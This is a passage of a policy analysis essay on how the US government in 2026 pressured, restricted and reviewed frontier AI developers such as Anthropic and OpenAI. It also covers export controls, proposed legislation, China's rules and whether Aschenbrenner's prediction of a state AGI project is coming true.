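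Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", the danger that a system will not do what its users intend. But the plan was to use commercial models and benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars private investors were already spending. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* assigns the state this same role of customer.

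The new clause conflicted with Anthropic's existing contract, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise Hegseth would invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

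Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government often uses the act to put its orders ahead of other customers'. The act also lets the president control how companies distribute goods and services and compel them to accept contracts, but courts have rarely had to decide the limits of these powers. President Biden had applied the act to AI only to make developers report on their training and safety tests.

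The government's case depended on what it demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on different terms. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model without safeguards, it would be demanding a product the company did not make, and the law does not clearly allow that. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth did not have to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change a company's behaviour.

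Anthropic did not give way, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth was treating the company both as a danger to the armed forces and as so essential that the government might have to compel its help.

The courts have not settled whether the Pentagon can blacklist Anthropic. In April a federal appeals court refused to block the blacklisting, although another judge had reached different conclusions, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). In late August the federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the supply-chain risk label was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not suggest a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*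 (2026). A Pentagon official insisted afterwards that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Anthropic is fighting a second designation, under a different law, in another court.

The dispute shows that an army may want a general-purpose model badly enough to threaten its developer, and that a developer can refuse, remain privately owned and win at least one court ruling.

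### The two June directives

Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerned hacking. Officials would develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with the government. The public might wait longer, because the 30 days end when the partners get the model.

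Officials had noticed what the new models could do, but industry could still influence their response. The order was stricter in draft. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser.

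The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the voluntary scheme. Major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The order also provided no new funding.

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, in which he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. Aschenbrenner expects a similar advantage from superintelligence, but the president relied mainly on purchasing. Agencies must buy from several suppliers and make sure that no company can switch off or secretly change a system their staff depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these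 policies, though temporary exceptions are allowed.

The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology. The government could help them vet staff, guard data centres and prevent distillation. The partnerships were voluntary, which suggests that the government had not decided to take over the developers.

Observers disagreed about what the directives meant. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the June order and the action against Anthropic ten days later as signs of a shift towards the "securitisation of frontier AI". An analysis from China's Fudan University (2026) concludes from the two directives that American policy still favoured innovation and light regulation. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the administration wanted companies to build stronger models as fast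 as possible, but also wanted to see them first.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable or Mythos models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

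An American company reportedly prompted the letter by telling senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Getting around them might give users the hacking abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls the use of these powers novel for several reasons:

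- The department had apparently never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology.
- It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer does not receive the technology or source code.
- The second power concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner.

Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the Trump administration had itself abandoned the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for controlling model weights. A customer with staff in Canada sued.

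S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action in advance and did not need to. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

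The government almost immediately cut off users' access to the most capable models on sale, even though its legal authority to do so was uncertain and it owned no share of the company.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June it announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but the government asked for a limited one. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

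Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He gives the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In his account, the government sets a secret standard, sees models before others do, influences who gets early access and decides when the public can use them. No single step creates a licensing system, but a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will treat the next request as an order.

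Conner is especially worried about secrecy. The administration finished its framework for covered models in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether a developer may share them with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still withholding the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Conner points out that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's.

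Critics with different politics concluded that the order may not be voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's announcement, calls it a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, adds that the government can use its contracts to require what the order leaves voluntary, so a developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon may have little choice about early access.

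The order itself contains a clause against this interpretation. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The June letter does not strictly contradict that clause, because the clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and Lutnick used export-control law. Conner does see a stark contradiction, and the legal distinction makes little practical difference to a developer whose model has gone offline.

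An analysis on the website Just Security argues that Trump could not have created mandatory licensing by executive order, because courts would quickly stop a scheme that neither an existing law nor a new one from Congress allowed. Trump has also continued to reject regulation in public. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported that month in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

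Developers are also still publishing open weights, which a full licensing system would probably cover. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December. This is weaker evidence against the existence of such a system than it looks, because Ergo is well behind the best closed models and the secret threshold may not cover it. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

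Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI wanted to release the model and waited for the government's approval. It is less convincing as an account of a permanent system, because the public evidence is mainly two cases from the same month and a framework that few people have read. A developer that ignored a request would not clearly be breaking any law, and it might win in court if the government retaliated. But Judge Lin ruled about six months after Hegseth's threat, which is a long time to wait when competitors release new models every few months.

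### Congress and Amodei's proposal

Congress could replace these improvised measures with a law but has not done so. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, the news site Transformer compares three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
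| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval required before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would explicitly create the kind of licensing system that the June order disclaims. The SAFE AI Act would intervene most in the companies' internal operations, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If AI systems that match the best human researchers arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, these measures could come too late.

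Amodei asks for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes that a company with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop that could turn a small lead into a large one. How far it would set a company back depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose a company could work 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a 90-day wait, it would make 90 days' progress at the old pace instead of 135. With the new model, it could make up the missing 45 days in 30, so the wait would delay it by a month. If the new model doubled the pace, the delay would be a month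 and a half.

If a company waited before each much stronger model and its foreign rivals did not, it would lose the length of each wait from its lead. Measured leads are two to ten months, so a few such waits could matter a great deal. If every developer waited, the order of the companies might stay the same while governments and researchers gained time. The proposal to wait therefore makes most sense with an international agreement, or with a lead long enough to use some of it for safety.

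According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, again advising Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry shapes to serve itself. Sacks has a point about tests and paperwork, which large companies can afford more easily than start-ups. But the wait and the power to block training would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's earlier call to slow down, but that does not settle whether the plan is regulatory capture. Competitors might agree because they see the same danger or because they all want to keep newcomers out.

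### China and the international response

The November chip rule treats AI as a security matter in a different way. It requires licences for chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule targets a rival's ability to build models, regardless of what those models do.

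China regulates its own developers more formally than the United States does, but for different reasons. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Their systems must also uphold "core socialist values". The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, says the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products citizens can use and warns that review in Washington could develop the same way.

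China's rules show that a state may take control of AI products before they become dangerous weapons. China introduced the rules years before any model could attack a network, and they concern political speech much more than military power. They exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

The Chinese government has guarded its researchers more closely. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information.

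Yet less than five months after Lutnick's letter took Mythos 5 offline, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. Anyone in the world could then download it.

The Chinese government did not stop the release, which is evidence against the view that dangerous capability forces every state to take control. It may have allowed the release because China was behind the United States and would not have gained a lead by keeping the model secret. The government might also have a secret AI programme, which the conduct of commercial developers would not reveal.

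International efforts have so far produced calls and declarations. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's November report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

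### What prompted the American measures

The argument for inevitability predicts that states will act because of what AI can do. Some of the American measures fit this prediction much better than others:

| Step | Most likely main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January memorandum | Rivalry | Hegseth justified it as a race, three months before Mythos Preview |
| Threat and blacklisting | Politics and a contract dispute | Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation |
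| June executive order | Demonstrated capability | It followed Mythos Preview and covers models by their hacking ability |
| Letter to Anthropic | Demonstrated capability, perhaps with politics | A reported way around safeguards, but also a long feud |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Demonstrated capability | The government reviewed the model's abilities before launch |
| November chip rule | Rivalry | It targets Chinese companies, not a particular ability |

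The timing of the policy change is the best evidence that capability mattered. The jump in AI hacking ability in April 2026 explains why the policy changed in the middle of that year. Rivalry with China and the administration's hostility to regulation do not explain it, since both were present throughout 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the change as a move from giving companies a relatively free hand to a "more cautious, custodial stance".

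The letter to Anthropic is the hardest case to interpret. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the government's approach "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The administration had been fighting the company for months, and a worldwide ban was a very broad response to a single report about safeguards. But only two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had signed its own contract for classified work with the Pentagon. Hostility to Anthropic cannot explain both restrictions. It might explain why the government sent Anthropic a compulsory letter and OpenAI only a request, but another possible reason is that Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not.

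Hegseth's threats in February were part of a dispute over who set the limits on military use of Anthropic's model. The model's capability also mattered, since he would probably not have fought so hard over a product that wasn't useful. But a different defense secretary could have bought the same model on Anthropic's terms, as the Pentagon originally did.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction so far

*Situational Awareness* describes the core researchers moving to a secure location and the state taking over the most important decisions. Aschenbrenner predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, so events in 2026 can only show whether the United States is moving in that direction.

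The government has acted as Aschenbrenner expected on several points. Officials have noticed frontier AI's new abilities, the armed forces want the latest models, and the government has restricted foreign access and delayed a release. He deserves credit for expecting this much involvement from a government that might oppose regulation.

The main part of the prediction has not come true. No public evidence shows the government directing a project to build AGI, and the leading companies still own their models, raise their own money and choose their own research. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility and "not a private business decision". The absence of government control over security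 is significant because Aschenbrenner considered such control one of the main reasons for a state project.

Whether the prediction has come true also depends on what "some form" of government project includes. If ordinary defence contracts count, as Aschenbrenner allows, the government had its project by January 2026, and the prediction was too easy to be informative. If the state must direct how companies build superintelligence, the steps taken in 2026 are at most preparations. On this reading, Aschenbrenner will have been wrong if the companies still run their own frontier research at the end of 2028 and the government only buys, tests and delays the results.
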